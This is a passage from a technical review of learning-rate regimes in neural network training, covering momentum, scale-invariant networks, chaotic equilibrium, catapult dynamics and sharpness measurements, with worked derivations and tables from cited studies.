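Smith and colleagues found that momentum helps when curvature limits the learning rate. This seems to contradict a benefit confined to small steps, but they retuned the learning rate for each method, whereas the VGG-13 runs held $\eta$ at 0.001, where a momentum factor of 0.9 raises the effective rate to 0.01. Part of the speed-up in those runs may come from longer steps. Leclerc and Madry looked for runs with and without momentum whose loss curves matched, and found a match for every plain-SGD rate between 0.005 and 2, a range that excludes 0.001. In one case, plain SGD at $\eta\approx0.92$ matched momentum of 0.9 at $\eta=0.1$, for which the usual formula gives an effective rate of 1.

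That match also shows that the regimes are loosely defined. Plain SGD trained this network successfully at a learning rate of 0.92, so a plain run at 0.1 is well below the highest usable rate, yet it serves as an example of the large-step regime. Leclerc and Madry could not find a sharp boundary between the regimes, and learning rates in between seemed to give a mixture of the two behaviours.

They used the distinction to simplify the learning-rate schedule to two stages, plain SGD with large steps followed by SGD with small steps and strong momentum. On CIFAR-10 the settings were $\eta\approx0.92$ without momentum, then $\eta=0.005$ with $m=0.95$. On ImageNet, with an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), they were $\eta=1$ without momentum, then $\eta=10^{-4}$ with $m=0.995$. For at least one choice of switching epoch, the two-stage schedule matched or beat a standard three-stage one on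 both datasets. Picking the best switching epoch after the fact favours the new schedule, so the result is better evidence that it performs as well as the standard one than that it performs better.

### Why the weight norm has to stay fixed

In a network with batch normalisation, a constant $\eta$ doesn't mean a constant step in any useful sense. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by a positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, a property called scale invariance. Only the direction of those weights matters. If their norm doubles, the gradient halves, so each step is half as long on a weight vector twice as long and turns it by a quarter as much. The rate that governs the change of direction is therefore the effective learning rate

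$$\tilde\eta=\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}.$$

(This is a different quantity from the effective learning rate of momentum, $\eta/(1-m)$.)

The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always perpendicular to the weights, so every plain SGD step increases the weight norm and lowers the effective learning rate $\tilde\eta$. Weight decay reduces the norm and raises $\tilde\eta$ again. A run at constant $\eta$ can therefore drift from one regime into another.

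Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, removed this drift. They froze the last layer and the adjustable parts of the normalisation layers, which made the whole network scale-invariant, and rescaled the weights to their initial norm after every step. This departs slightly from plain SGD but keeps $\tilde\eta$ constant.

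### Convergence, chaotic equilibrium and divergence

The experiments used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs with a batch size of 128. The effective learning rates ranged from $10^{-7}$ to 5, with extra values near the boundaries between regimes. All runs started from the same weights and saw the same mini-batches in the same order, so they differed only in learning rate. Repeating the experiments with a different random seed for each run gave the same overall pattern.

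At low learning rates the training loss falls to very low values and keeps falling, which Kodryan and colleagues call convergence. Above a threshold, in what they call chaotic equilibrium, the loss stops falling and fluctuates around a level well above its minimum but well below that of guessing. This level rises with the learning rate. At the highest rates, in the divergence regime, accuracy is no better than random guessing. Training loss separates the first regime from the second, and accuracy separates the second from the third.

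As a further check on the second boundary, they replaced the gradient with a random vector, scaled to keep the step length the same. In both the resulting random walk and the diverging runs, the weights at adjacent steps were almost uncorrelated, but they were strongly correlated in chaotic equilibrium. The training loss of the diverging runs was never below that of the random walk.

Runs near the boundaries between regimes are harder to classify. One run stayed at a plateau for a while and then abruptly converged. Another, between equilibrium and divergence, occasionally reached a region of lower loss but soon returned to chance-level accuracy.

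A simple function shows how a plateau can arise. Take one pair of weights and the scale-invariant loss $\alpha x^2/(x^2+y^2)$. On the unit circle, its curvature at the minimum is $2\alpha$, so the usual limit $2/\lambda$ becomes $1/\alpha$. Below that rate, gradient descent converges. Above it, the weights cannot run off to infinity as they do on a parabola, because the loss never exceeds $\alpha$. Kodryan and colleagues proved that it instead settles at

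$$\frac12\left(\alpha-\frac1{\tilde\eta}\right).$$

The next example adds three such functions with $\alpha=1$, 2 and 4, and holds the total squared norm of all the weights at 1. A pair with squared norm $\rho_i^2$ has an effective rate of $\tilde\eta/\rho_i^2$, so it converges only if $\rho_i^2>\tilde\eta\alpha_i$. The squared norms add up to 1, so all three pairs can converge only if $\tilde\eta<1/7\approx0.143$. A run at $\tilde\eta=0.1$ converged, one at 0.2 hovered around a fixed level and one at 0.5 was erratic.

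The level is stable because a pair that takes long steps gains norm, which lowers its effective learning rate. At 0.2, each pair ends up at 1.4 times its threshold, and the predicted total loss is 1, compared with an average of 3.5 for weights pointing in random directions. This model has no mini-batches, so a fluctuating plateau can occur without gradient noise.

### What happens on each side of the first boundary

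Within the convergence regime, runs with higher learning rates reached solutions with lower test error and smaller mini-batch gradients, whose size Kodryan and colleagues use to measure sharpness. These solutions were in separate basins, with high loss along the straight line between them, even though the runs shared their starting weights and mini-batches. After convergence, lowering the rate or raising it slightly kept a run on the same course. A large increase made the loss jump, and the run then settled in a flatter basin.

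In chaotic equilibrium, changing the learning rate moved the loss to the level for the new rate. The saved weights also provide evidence about Leclerc and Madry's proposed explanation. At low and moderate rates within this regime, the loss along the line between two checkpoints of one run was nearly convex and much lower in the middle than at the ends. The weights were therefore bouncing between the walls of one valley. Barriers appeared between checkpoints only at the highest rates in the regime, as they would if the run were moving between basins.

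Measured sharpness was highest at the boundary between convergence and equilibrium. Kodryan and colleagues suspect that runs must pass through a zone of high sharpness to reach low loss, and that only small enough steps can get through. The peak was clearer when 20 per cent of the labels were randomised. Test error and sharpness then rose and fell together during training in converging runs, while runs with learning rates just above the boundary stayed at the peak.

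The boundary also depends on the network and the data. The narrowest networks hardly reached the convergence regime, and image augmentation had much the same effect as using a smaller network. In conventional training, with momentum, augmentation and all weights free, Kodryan and colleagues saw only convergence and equilibrium. At very high learning rates, the last layer's weights grew until they overflowed. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the boundary between the two regimes was at a learning rate of about 0.01, and the best constant rate was the largest one that still converged.

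### Subregimes 2A and 2B

Two runs in chaotic equilibrium can have loss and accuracy curves that differ little except in level. To distinguish such runs, Lobacheva, Pockonechnyy and colleagues (2023), in *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization*, tested how each one turned out when training continued at a lower learning rate, and found that chaotic equilibrium has two parts. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, extended the test to more networks and datasets and examined what the networks had learned.

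The main experiment used the scale-invariant ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128:

1. Train for 200 epochs at a constant pre-training rate, long enough for the loss to converge or stabilise.
2. From the final weights, train for another 200 epochs at a constant fine-tuning rate, always one from the convergence regime. Repeat this for several fine-tuning rates.
3. Separately, continue for a few epochs at the pre-training rate and average the weights from successive epochs, a method called stochastic weight averaging.
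4. Compare the test accuracies of the resulting networks and the distances and barriers between them.

The barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the error on the straight line between their weights exceeds the linear interpolation of their errors. Two networks with no barrier are linearly connected.

After pre-training in the convergence regime, neither averaging nor fine-tuning at an equal or lower learning rate changed the accuracy much. Fine-tuning at a much higher rate could improve it, but was not considerably better than training at that rate from the start.

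Subregime 2A lies just above the convergence threshold. Fine-tuning from this subregime led to about the same test accuracy at every learning rate, and that accuracy was higher than any constant rate in the convergence regime had reached. The fine-tuned networks were close together and linearly connected, and the averaged network was mostly connected to them too. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conjecture that a run in this subregime bounces between the walls of a bowl whose bottom contains only good solutions.

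At higher rates, in subregime 2B, this advantage disappeared. Fine-tuned networks were worse, and their accuracy depended on the fine-tuning rate. The angles between them grew, and barriers in training error appeared. Lobacheva and colleagues found that fine-tuning from 2B could even do worse than training from scratch at the same low rate. The test-error barriers mostly stayed low in 2B, possibly only because one of the two networks had a high test error, which raises the interpolated value from which the barrier is measured.

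Starting in 2B lowers accuracy partly because the rate then drops too abruptly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues inserted one extra stage of 200 epochs at a rate from 2A before the final drop, which restored almost all the lost accuracy. Most practical schedules lower the rate gradually and so pass through 2A. In the small convolutional network, starting in 2B barely reduced accuracy even without the extra stage.

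Fine-tuning diverged networks at very low learning rates gave better networks than training from random weights at the same rates. This is probably because divergence leaves some groups of weights with very small norms, and so with high effective learning rates.

### Features learned in 2A

Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a two-class problem in which each example has 16 features, any one of which is enough to classify it. They trained small fully connected networks on 512 examples and tested them on examples with only one informative feature. At low learning rates, the networks had similarly poor accuracy on every feature. In regime 2A, they specialised in a few features and did better overall, and this remained true after fine-tuning at a low rate. In regime 2B, they learned all the features less well.

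The CIFAR-10 experiment divided each image into bands of spatial frequency and tested the network on one band at a time. Accuracy on the middle frequencies, which carry much of the useful detail in natural images, was highest after pre-training in regime 2A. This pattern was much less clear in the small convolutional network, so it depends partly on the architecture.

Sharpness was less closely related to generalisation. Among fine-tuned networks with the same training loss, some with similar test error differed in sharpness by almost a factor of two.

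### The boundary depends on the training time

Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that a run converges if its training loss comes close to its minimum by the end of training, which without heavy augmentation means nearly 100 per cent training accuracy. They continued runs near the convergence threshold until the loss reached $10^{-3}$, for up to 20,000 epochs. Some learning rates that had failed to converge in 200 epochs eventually did, though the time needed rose steeply with the rate. The threshold is therefore a narrow zone whose position depends on the epoch budget. The continued runs reached about the same test accuracy as networks fine-tuned after training at the same rates. Sadrtdinov and colleagues expect that the rate giving the best fine-tuned networks would not converge in any realistic number of epochs.

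A further experiment tested conventional training on a standard ResNet-18 with momentum, weight decay and augmentation, and no restriction on the weight norm. The best starting learning rates were again at the lower end of chaotic equilibrium. Fine-tuning from there reached about 95 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, no worse than a standard schedule. At higher starting rates, the final networks differed and were no longer linearly connected.

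The boundary is less reliable in the check with augmented images. Runs with small learning rates did not fit the training set in 200 epochs, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues placed the boundary at roughly the learning rate with the best accuracy after pre-training. This defines the regime by test accuracy, whereas the controlled experiments defined it by training loss. Similar patterns appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, and less strongly in a vision transformer trained with Adam.

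### Network size against batch size

Each of these learning-rate scans kept the batch size fixed, at 256 for VGG-13, 128 for the main scale-invariant runs, 32 for the synthetic problem and 512 for the vision transformer. Each scan therefore locates a boundary at only one batch size, which isn't enough to tell a limit on temperature from a cap on the learning rate.

In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 at many batch sizes, always with $\eta=0.05$ and the same weight decay. Each run lasted up to 150 epochs and stopped early if the loss stopped changing. They averaged five runs for each combination of width and batch size. A smaller batch at constant $\eta$ means a higher temperature, so the experiments vary both network size and temperature.

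They sorted the cells by training loss and by three other measures. The first was curvature, meaning the sharpness and the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). The second, mode connectivity, starts from two networks trained from different random weights. It looks for a curved path between them along which the loss is low, by training a bend in the path. At the point on the path where the loss $L$ departs most from the average of the two ends, the measure is

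$$\tfrac12\left(L(\text{first})+L(\text{second})\right)-L(\text{path}).$$

In most of the experiments, $L$ is the training error in per cent. If both networks have zero error and the error along the path rises to 20 per cent, the connectivity is $-20$. A value near zero means the networks are well connected, and a large positive value means they were not well trained. The third measure, similarity, compares the outputs of separately trained networks on blends of training images.

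| Phase | Typical settings | Training loss | Hessian | Connectivity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Narrow, small batch | High | Large | Negative | – |
| II | Wide, small batch | High | Large | Positive | – |
| III | Narrow, large batch | Near zero | Small | Negative | Low |
| IV-A | Wide, large batch | Near zero | Small | Near zero | Lower |
| IV-B | Wide, moderate batch | Near zero | Small | Near zero | Higher |

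The training loss was more than ten times lower in phases III and IV than in phases I and II, so it marks that boundary well. The Hessian was also smaller in III and IV. Neither measure separates III from IV, because the loss is almost zero in both and the Hessian was almost the same in III and IV-A. Test accuracy was lower in III than in IV-A, and highest in IV-B. The change from IV-A to IV-B was gradual, so the division between them is partly a matter of convenience.

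With 10 per cent of the labels randomised, narrow networks had their best test accuracy in phases I and II, where the training loss was still well above zero, rather than in phase III, where it was almost exactly zero. A band of low accuracy also appeared along the boundary between high and near-zero loss. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results in phase III to low temperature throughout training, which may have kept SGD from finding better minima. They saw unconverged runs do better only when the learning rate was constant.

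The grid has limits as a map of training regimes. Yang and colleagues found the same phases when they varied the learning rate or the weight decay instead of the batch size, but similar-looking maps don't test whether only $\eta/B$ matters. Width also changes the loss surface, so comparing runs at different widths doesn't show how one network responds to its training settings. Because the weight norm was not fixed, the effective learning rate could also drift during a run.

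### When loss and accuracy disagree

Accuracy can change a great deal while the loss hardly moves. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found an extreme case in networks that start from very small weights. Accuracy rises quickly early in training, then collapses, and recovers much later. The loss stays nearly flat through the rise and much of the collapse, and starts to drop noticeably around the time accuracy is lowest.

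The explanation is simplest for a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices. The correct mapping from inputs to classes is a sum of patterns with strengths $s_j$ (its singular values). While the weights are tiny, the average contribution of pattern $j$ grows as $\sinh(2s_j\tau)$, where $\tau$ is rescaled training time. If two patterns have strengths 2 and 1, their contributions at $\tau=0.1$ are in the ratio 2.04, close to the correct ratio of 2, so the network ranks the classes well even though its outputs are tiny. At $\tau=2$ the ratio is about 55, so the stronger pattern dominates and the network misclassifies examples that depend on the weaker one. Accuracy recovers once the stronger pattern has finished growing and the weaker one catches up.

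Gusev and colleagues proved that a two-layer network's training accuracy can rise to 100 per cent, fall to 0 and then return permanently to 100 per cent. Their task assigns each of $p$ inputs to one of $p$ outputs at random, so some outputs receive several inputs and have stronger patterns. The result holds when the hidden layer has more than about $0.63p$ neurons, in the limit where the initial weights go to zero and then $p$ goes to infinity. If each output instead receives exactly one input, all the patterns are equally strong and accuracy never falls.

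The proofs use gradient flow, which has no mini-batches or finite steps, so neither $\eta$ nor $B$ can explain the collapse in the theory. In the experiments, the main control was the scale of the initial weights. Gusev and colleagues also saw the effect in nonlinear networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in both training and test accuracy. At the bottom of the well, a run has a flat loss and low accuracy, like a diverged run, although its steps may be tiny. Sorting runs at an early epoch could put the two in the same class.

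Test loss can also mislead by rising sharply when accuracy barely changes. Suppose a classifier has a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 on each of 1,000 test images. If it becomes confidently wrong on one of them and gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, that image's loss becomes 13.8 and the average rises to about 0.024. The average loss has more than doubled, while accuracy has dropped by 0.1 percentage points.

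A noisy plateau in the training loss also has several possible causes. In the three-pair model, steps that are too long for the curvature keep the loss high even without noise. On the parabola with additive noise, mini-batches keep it high even at a learning rate well below the stability limit. A run can also end at a high loss because the network is too small for its data or because training stops too early. Full-batch runs at the same learning rates would separate the effect of noise from that of step length, but among the studies that sorted runs by learning rate, only Leclerc and Madry report them.

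## Measurements of curvature in the first steps of training

Measuring the sharpness $\lambda_{\max}$ shows how close a stable run is to instability, because the learning rate can be compared with the stability limit $2/\lambda_{\max}$. A loss curve only shows that a run has already become unstable. In the first few steps, the sharpness can also drop a long way while the loss falls smoothly, so measuring it reveals changes that sorting runs by loss would miss.

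### Measuring sharpness

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store. The product of the Hessian with a vector $v$ can be computed without forming the Hessian, because it is the gradient of a single number, $v\cdot\nabla L$, with $v$ held fixed. The software that computes ordinary gradients can compute this product with a small multiple of the work needed for one gradient.

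Power iteration estimates the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian and rescaling it to length one. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the vector gradually aligns with the sharpest direction and the factor by which its length changes approaches $\lambda_{\max}$. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 8, the ratio of the second component to the first shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per round, to about 1 per cent of its initial value after 20 rounds.

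Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) used 20 rounds of power iteration in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*. They estimated the Hessian on 2,048 random training examples for squared error (half the squared difference between output and target) and on 4,096 for cross-entropy, which needs a larger sample. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, so it can return a strongly negative eigenvalue instead of the largest positive one. This happened early in the training of an 18-layer residual network in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023).

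Since the stability limit differs so much between networks, researchers often write the learning rate as $\eta=c/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the sharpness at initialisation, so that $c=2$ is the stability limit at initialisation for every network. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) reports a $2/\lambda_0$ of 6.25 for a fully connected network on MNIST and 0.18 for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. A learning rate of 1 therefore means $c=0.32$ for the first network and about 11 for the second.

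### The catapult

On a parabola, every run with $c>2$ diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues predicted three phases for wide networks trained with squared error:

- In the lazy phase, $c<2$, the network trains in the lazy regime and the curvature barely changes early on.
- In the catapult phase, from $c=2$ up to some maximum, the loss first grows exponentially while the curvature falls. Once the curvature is below $2/\eta$, the loss comes down and training converges to a flatter minimum.
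- In the divergent phase, above the maximum, the loss never recovers.

One measure of curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. This matrix has one row and one column per training example, and each entry is the dot product of the network's output gradients on two examples, divided by the number of training examples. In wide networks, its largest eigenvalue is close to the sharpness.

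The phases come from a model with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, no nonlinearity, and a single training example with input 1 and target 0. Its weights are two vectors $u$ and $v$, its output is $f=u\cdot v/\sqrt n$, and its loss is $f^2/2$. The kernel is a single number, $\lambda=(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/n$. One step of gradient descent subtracts $\eta f v/\sqrt n$ from $u$ and $\eta f u/\sqrt n$ from $v$. Multiplying out gives, exactly,

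$$\frac{f_{t+1}}{f_t}=1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2}{n}f_t^2,\qquad \lambda_t-\lambda_{t+1}=\frac{\eta}{n}\,(4-\eta\lambda_t)\,f_t^2.$$

The first equation is the parabola's multiplier plus a small correction. The second gives the fall in curvature. The 4 appears because a smaller output requires smaller weights, and the $-\eta\lambda_t$ appears because long steps lengthen the weight vectors. The curvature falls at every step as long as $\eta\lambda_t<4$, but the fall is proportional to $f_t^2/n$, which is tiny in a wide network until the output becomes large.

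Take $n=1{,}000$, $\lambda_0=2$, $f_0=1$ and $\eta=1.5$, so that $c=3$:

| Step | Output $f$ | Loss | Curvature $\lambda$ | $\eta\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| 3 | −7.8 | 30 | 1.97 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

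At first the multiplier is about $1-3=-2$, so the output doubles in size and changes sign at each step. By step 5, $f^2/n$ has grown to 0.37, which is large enough to make the curvature drop sharply. The loss starts to fall one step before the curvature goes below $2/\eta$, while $\eta\lambda$ is still 2.28, because the correction $\eta^2f^2/n$ cancels much of the overshoot. That correction disappears as $f$ shrinks, so the loss can reach zero only if the final curvature is below $2/\eta$. Here the curvature settles at about 0.12, far below the limit of 1.33.

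The output has to grow to roughly $\sqrt n$, which takes about 5 doublings for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 for $n=1{,}000{,}000$, so the catapult lasts on the order of $\log n$ steps. In a theory that makes the network infinitely wide but keeps the number of steps fixed, the curvature never falls, so the theory predicts divergence for every $c>2$. If $c>4$, the curvature rises instead under the second equation, and both the output and the curvature diverge.

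### Catapults in deep networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions with vanilla SGD and squared error. In both the MNIST network, which had three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, and the Wide-ResNet, the curvature stayed constant below $c=2$ and fell to less than $2/\eta$ above it, as predicted. The bump in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps.

The predicted upper boundary of $c=4$ was wrong for most networks. Networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, trained up to about $c=12$. With the smoother tanh nonlinearity, the maximum was closer to 4. The value 12 is an empirical fit, and Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU networks have an additional way of reducing curvature.

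With a fixed number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from the catapult phase. That comparison favours large learning rates, since small ones leave the weights near where they started. When every run instead had the same product of $\eta$ and number of steps, a convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the maximum learning rate and unrelated to curvature, while a Wide-ResNet still did best above $c=2$. A small network trained on 512 MNIST images with full-batch gradient descent also did best above $c=2$, so the benefit doesn't require gradient noise.

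### Four stages and four early phases

Kalra and Barkeshli measured sharpness through whole runs at many learning rates, depths and widths. (The width is the number of neurons per layer, or of channels in a convolutional network.) With squared error and a constant learning rate, a typical run has four stages:

1. an early transient of a few steps, in which loss and sharpness may change drastically;
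2. a saturation stage, in which sharpness is low and roughly constant;
3. progressive sharpening;
4. a late stage with sharpness near $2/\eta$.

The first two are so short that they are visible only on a logarithmic time axis.

To map the transient, they trained each network for $T_1=10$ steps at values of $c$ spaced about 7 per cent apart, and defined three boundaries from the curves of loss $L_t$ and sharpness $\lambda_t$:

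$$c_{\rm loss}=\min\{c:\max_{1\le t\le T_1}L_t>L_0\},\qquad c_{\rm sharp}=\min\{c:\max_{1\le t\le T_1}\lambda_t>\lambda_0\},$$

$$c_{\max}=\max\{c:L_t<10^5\ \text{for all }1\le t\le T_1\}.$$

Below $c_{\rm loss}$, loss and sharpness both fall from the start (sharpness reduction). Between $c_{\rm loss}$ and $c_{\rm sharp}$ the loss jumps while the sharpness still falls (loss catapult). Between $c_{\rm sharp}$ and $c_{\max}$ both jump before coming down, and beyond $c_{\max}$ the run diverges. These are the values for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 512:

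| Network | $c_{\rm loss}$ | $c_{\rm sharp}$ | $c_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow (5 layers, width 512) | 2.82 | 5.65 | 17.14 |
| Deep (10 layers, width 128) | 36.75 | 39.39 | 48.50 |

The shallow network diverges at a learning rate six times the one at which the first catapult appears. In the deep network, the learning rate at divergence is only a third higher than at the first catapult, and the loss-catapult phase is a single grid step wide.

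Averaged over ten initialisations, $c_{\rm loss}$ is close to 2 in very wide networks. It rises as networks become narrower or deeper, until it merges with $c_{\max}$, which grows with depth but can rise or fall with width. The spread between initialisations also grows, and in fully connected networks with more than about one layer per 16 neurons of width, the fluctuations hide the pattern.

The sharpness that remains after the transient behaves more regularly. Kalra and Barkeshli measured it around step $200/c$ and found that it stayed roughly constant up to about $c=2$, dropped steeply until about $c=8$ and then levelled off. The start of the drop, which they call $c_{\rm crit}$, stayed near 2 at every depth and width. In the deep convolutional network, learning rates between $c=2$ and $c\approx37$ are beyond the initial stability limit and lead to much flatter regions, yet the loss never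 rises, so using the loss curve alone would put the boundary almost 20 times too high.

The two-layer model suggests why. If the kernel is used as the curvature, the correction $\eta^2f^2/n$ averages $1/(n+1)$ at the first step when $c=2$. This changes the multiplier from $-1$ to about $-0.67$ for $n=2$ and hardly changes it for $n=512$. In two sample runs of the model, the loss first rose at $c=3.74$ for $n=2$ and at $c=2.1$ for $n=512$.

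Kalra and Barkeshli also tested whether a catapult moves the weights out of their original basin. They computed the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights after ten steps. In the shallow network, the loss on that line exceeded its initial value only from $c=5.65$ upwards, where the sharpness starts to jump. Between 2.82 and 5.65, the loss jumps during training but does not exceed its initial value along the line.

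### How the initial output affects sharpness

The early drop in sharpness depends on the network's initial output. When Kalra and Barkeshli set this output to zero, either by subtracting it or by zeroing the last layer, $c_{\rm loss}$ returned to about 2 at every depth and width, and the sharpness rose slightly at first.

Kalra, He and Barkeshli explain this by giving the two-layer model a positive target $y$. For an input of length one, the curvature then changes at each step by

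$$\frac{\eta}{n}\left[\eta\lambda_t(f_t-y)^2-4f_t(f_t-y)\right].$$

At small learning rates, the second term determines the sign. It is positive while the output lies between 0 and $y$, because the weights have to grow to produce a larger output. It is negative when the output starts beyond the target or on the wrong side of zero, because the weights first have to shrink. As they shrink, the run can approach the point where all weights are zero. The gradient is small there, so the curvature plateaus, then rises as the run moves away. This sequence reproduces the stages from early reduction to progressive sharpening. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the weight norm fell and rose at the corresponding times.

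Many runs, but not all, go through the four stages, and whether they do depends partly on the parameterisation, meaning how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Standard parameterisation uses one learning rate for all layers. Maximal update parameterisation (μP) scales each layer so that its features change by a similar amount at any width, and it starts wide networks with outputs near zero. In μP with small learning rates, Kalra and colleagues saw sharpness rise from the first step, with no early reduction. In standard parameterisation with large initial weights, sharpness never reached $2/\eta$, even after the loss fell below $10^{-5}$.

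### The break-even point

Progressive sharpening can't continue indefinitely at a fixed learning rate. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, define the break-even point as the first moment when

$$(1-\eta\lambda_{\max})^2+\eta^2s^2\,\frac{P-B}{B(P-1)}=1,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the examples' curvatures along the sharpest direction. Apart from the correction for sampling without repeats, this is the mean-square stability limit of the parabola. If $s$ is three times $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\eta=0.1$, a run reaches the limit at a sharpness of 20 with the full batch, about 10 at $B=9$ and 2 at $B=1$. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch should therefore stop the rise sooner and at a lower level.

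A larger learning rate and smaller batches both lowered the maximum sharpness reached during training. On CIFAR-10, a simple convolutional network reached a maximum of 26.27 at $\eta=0.1$ and 211.17 at $\eta=0.01$, both above the corresponding $2/\eta$ values of 20 and 200. Sharpness peaked when training accuracy was close to 60 per cent, which is early in training but long after the first ten steps.

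The variance of the gradients was also lower with the smaller batch size. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured both runs with batches of 128 and found that the total variance across all weights peaked at 5.56 for training with $B=10$ and 10.86 for $B=100$. Although each small-batch step is noisier, the run reaches regions where the gradients differ less between examples. Batch normalisation didn't remove the need for a large learning rate. The largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance reached 12.05 with batch normalisation at $\eta=0.001$, against 3.30 without it at $\eta=0.01$.

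The theory assumes that sharpness rises until the sharpest direction becomes unstable and then can't rise further. Jastrzębski and colleagues thought testing stability directly would take too much computation, so they instead checked whether each step lowered the training loss. Steps that raised it became common around the time the gradient covariance peaked.

In their runs sharpness rises from early on, whereas Kalra and Barkeshli usually saw it fall first. Kalra and Barkeshli noted the same disagreement with an earlier study by Jastrzębski and others, and thought differences in initialisation and learning-rate scaling probably explained it. The later results on parameterisation fit that explanation.

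### Where SGD departs from full-batch training

Most of these maps use a batch size of 512, while the theory behind the catapult uses the full batch. Kalra and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a three-layer network with squared error and batch sizes of 512, 128 and 32. The SGD runs began to differ clearly from the full-batch runs at around $B=128$ in standard parameterisation and at around $B=512$ in μP. At smaller batch sizes, noise dominated and the underlying pattern was hard to make out.

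With only three batch sizes tested, the change can be located only roughly, and a batch size of 512 is already a tenth of that training set. The change is also in how the loss and sharpness evolve, so it need not occur at the batch sizes where training speed or test accuracy changes.

The early phase diagram changes fairly little at smaller batch sizes. When Kalra and Barkeshli reduced $B$ from 512 to 128, the only boundary that moved noticeably was $c_{\rm sharp}$, which dropped in wide networks because random fluctuations can push the sharpness slightly above its initial value. This is a weakness of defining a boundary by any rise. The drop in sharpness around $c=2$ also became more gradual. Lewkowycz and colleagues expected all the phases to shift to smaller learning rates once noise dominates.

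Later work separates the rise of sharpness from the level at which it stops. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) gives bounds on the final sharpness that are numerically tight under gradient flow, which has no finite steps or mini-batches. The rise must therefore come from the data and the network, while $\eta$ and $B$ limit how far it goes. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), with $2/\eta=200$, sharpness rose early at the batch sizes shown and levelled off at about 191 for $B=50$, 207.4 for $B=1{,}000$ and 207.8 for the full batch. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) notes that earlier studies had seen the rise end sooner at smaller batch sizes but had not reported the value at which it ended, and derives a threshold from the curvature of the mini-batch loss.

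### What cross-entropy changes

With cross-entropy, the curvature depends on the network's outputs as well as its weights, and measurements are noisier. Kalra and Barkeshli found the boundaries in the same order, but in wide fully connected networks the loss first jumped at $c$ between about 4 and 8 instead of at 2. The drop in remaining sharpness began at $c$ between 2 and 4.

A two-layer model with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, gives part of the reason. Take two examples with the same input and opposite labels. Their summed loss has slope $\tanh(f/2)$, which is at most half of $f$ in size, while the squared loss has slope $f$. The output therefore keeps shrinking up to $\eta\lambda=4$, where $\lambda$ is the kernel. However, the Hessian already includes this factor of one half, so it doesn't explain the higher values of $c$ that Kalra and Barkeshli computed from the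 Hessian. They say there is still no complete explanation. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports that with logistic and exponential losses, whether a catapult occurs depends on how separable the classes are.

Cross-entropy also permits much larger learning rates in wide networks than squared error does. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) analyses SGD in standard parameterisation as the width $n$ goes to infinity. The learning rate must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$ with squared error, but only as $1/\sqrt n$ with cross-entropy, so quadrupling the width halves the usable rate under cross-entropy instead of quartering it.

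Haas and colleagues call the regime between the two rates controlled divergence. The network's raw outputs grow without limit as its width $n$ increases, but the loss and gradients stay bounded because the outputs affect training only after they are converted into probabilities. When Haas and colleagues reworked the two-layer catapult model in standard parameterisation, it still needed a rate of order $1/n$, so catapults alone can't explain why larger rates work. The initial sharpness in this parameterisation grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so their result implies that the largest usable $c$ grows with width. Kalra and Barkeshli had already observed this growth in $c$ under cross-entropy.

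The two losses also differ late in training. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) illustrates that sharpness stays near $2/\eta$ under squared error but falls again under cross-entropy after a period of oscillation.

### A cheaper measure for large models

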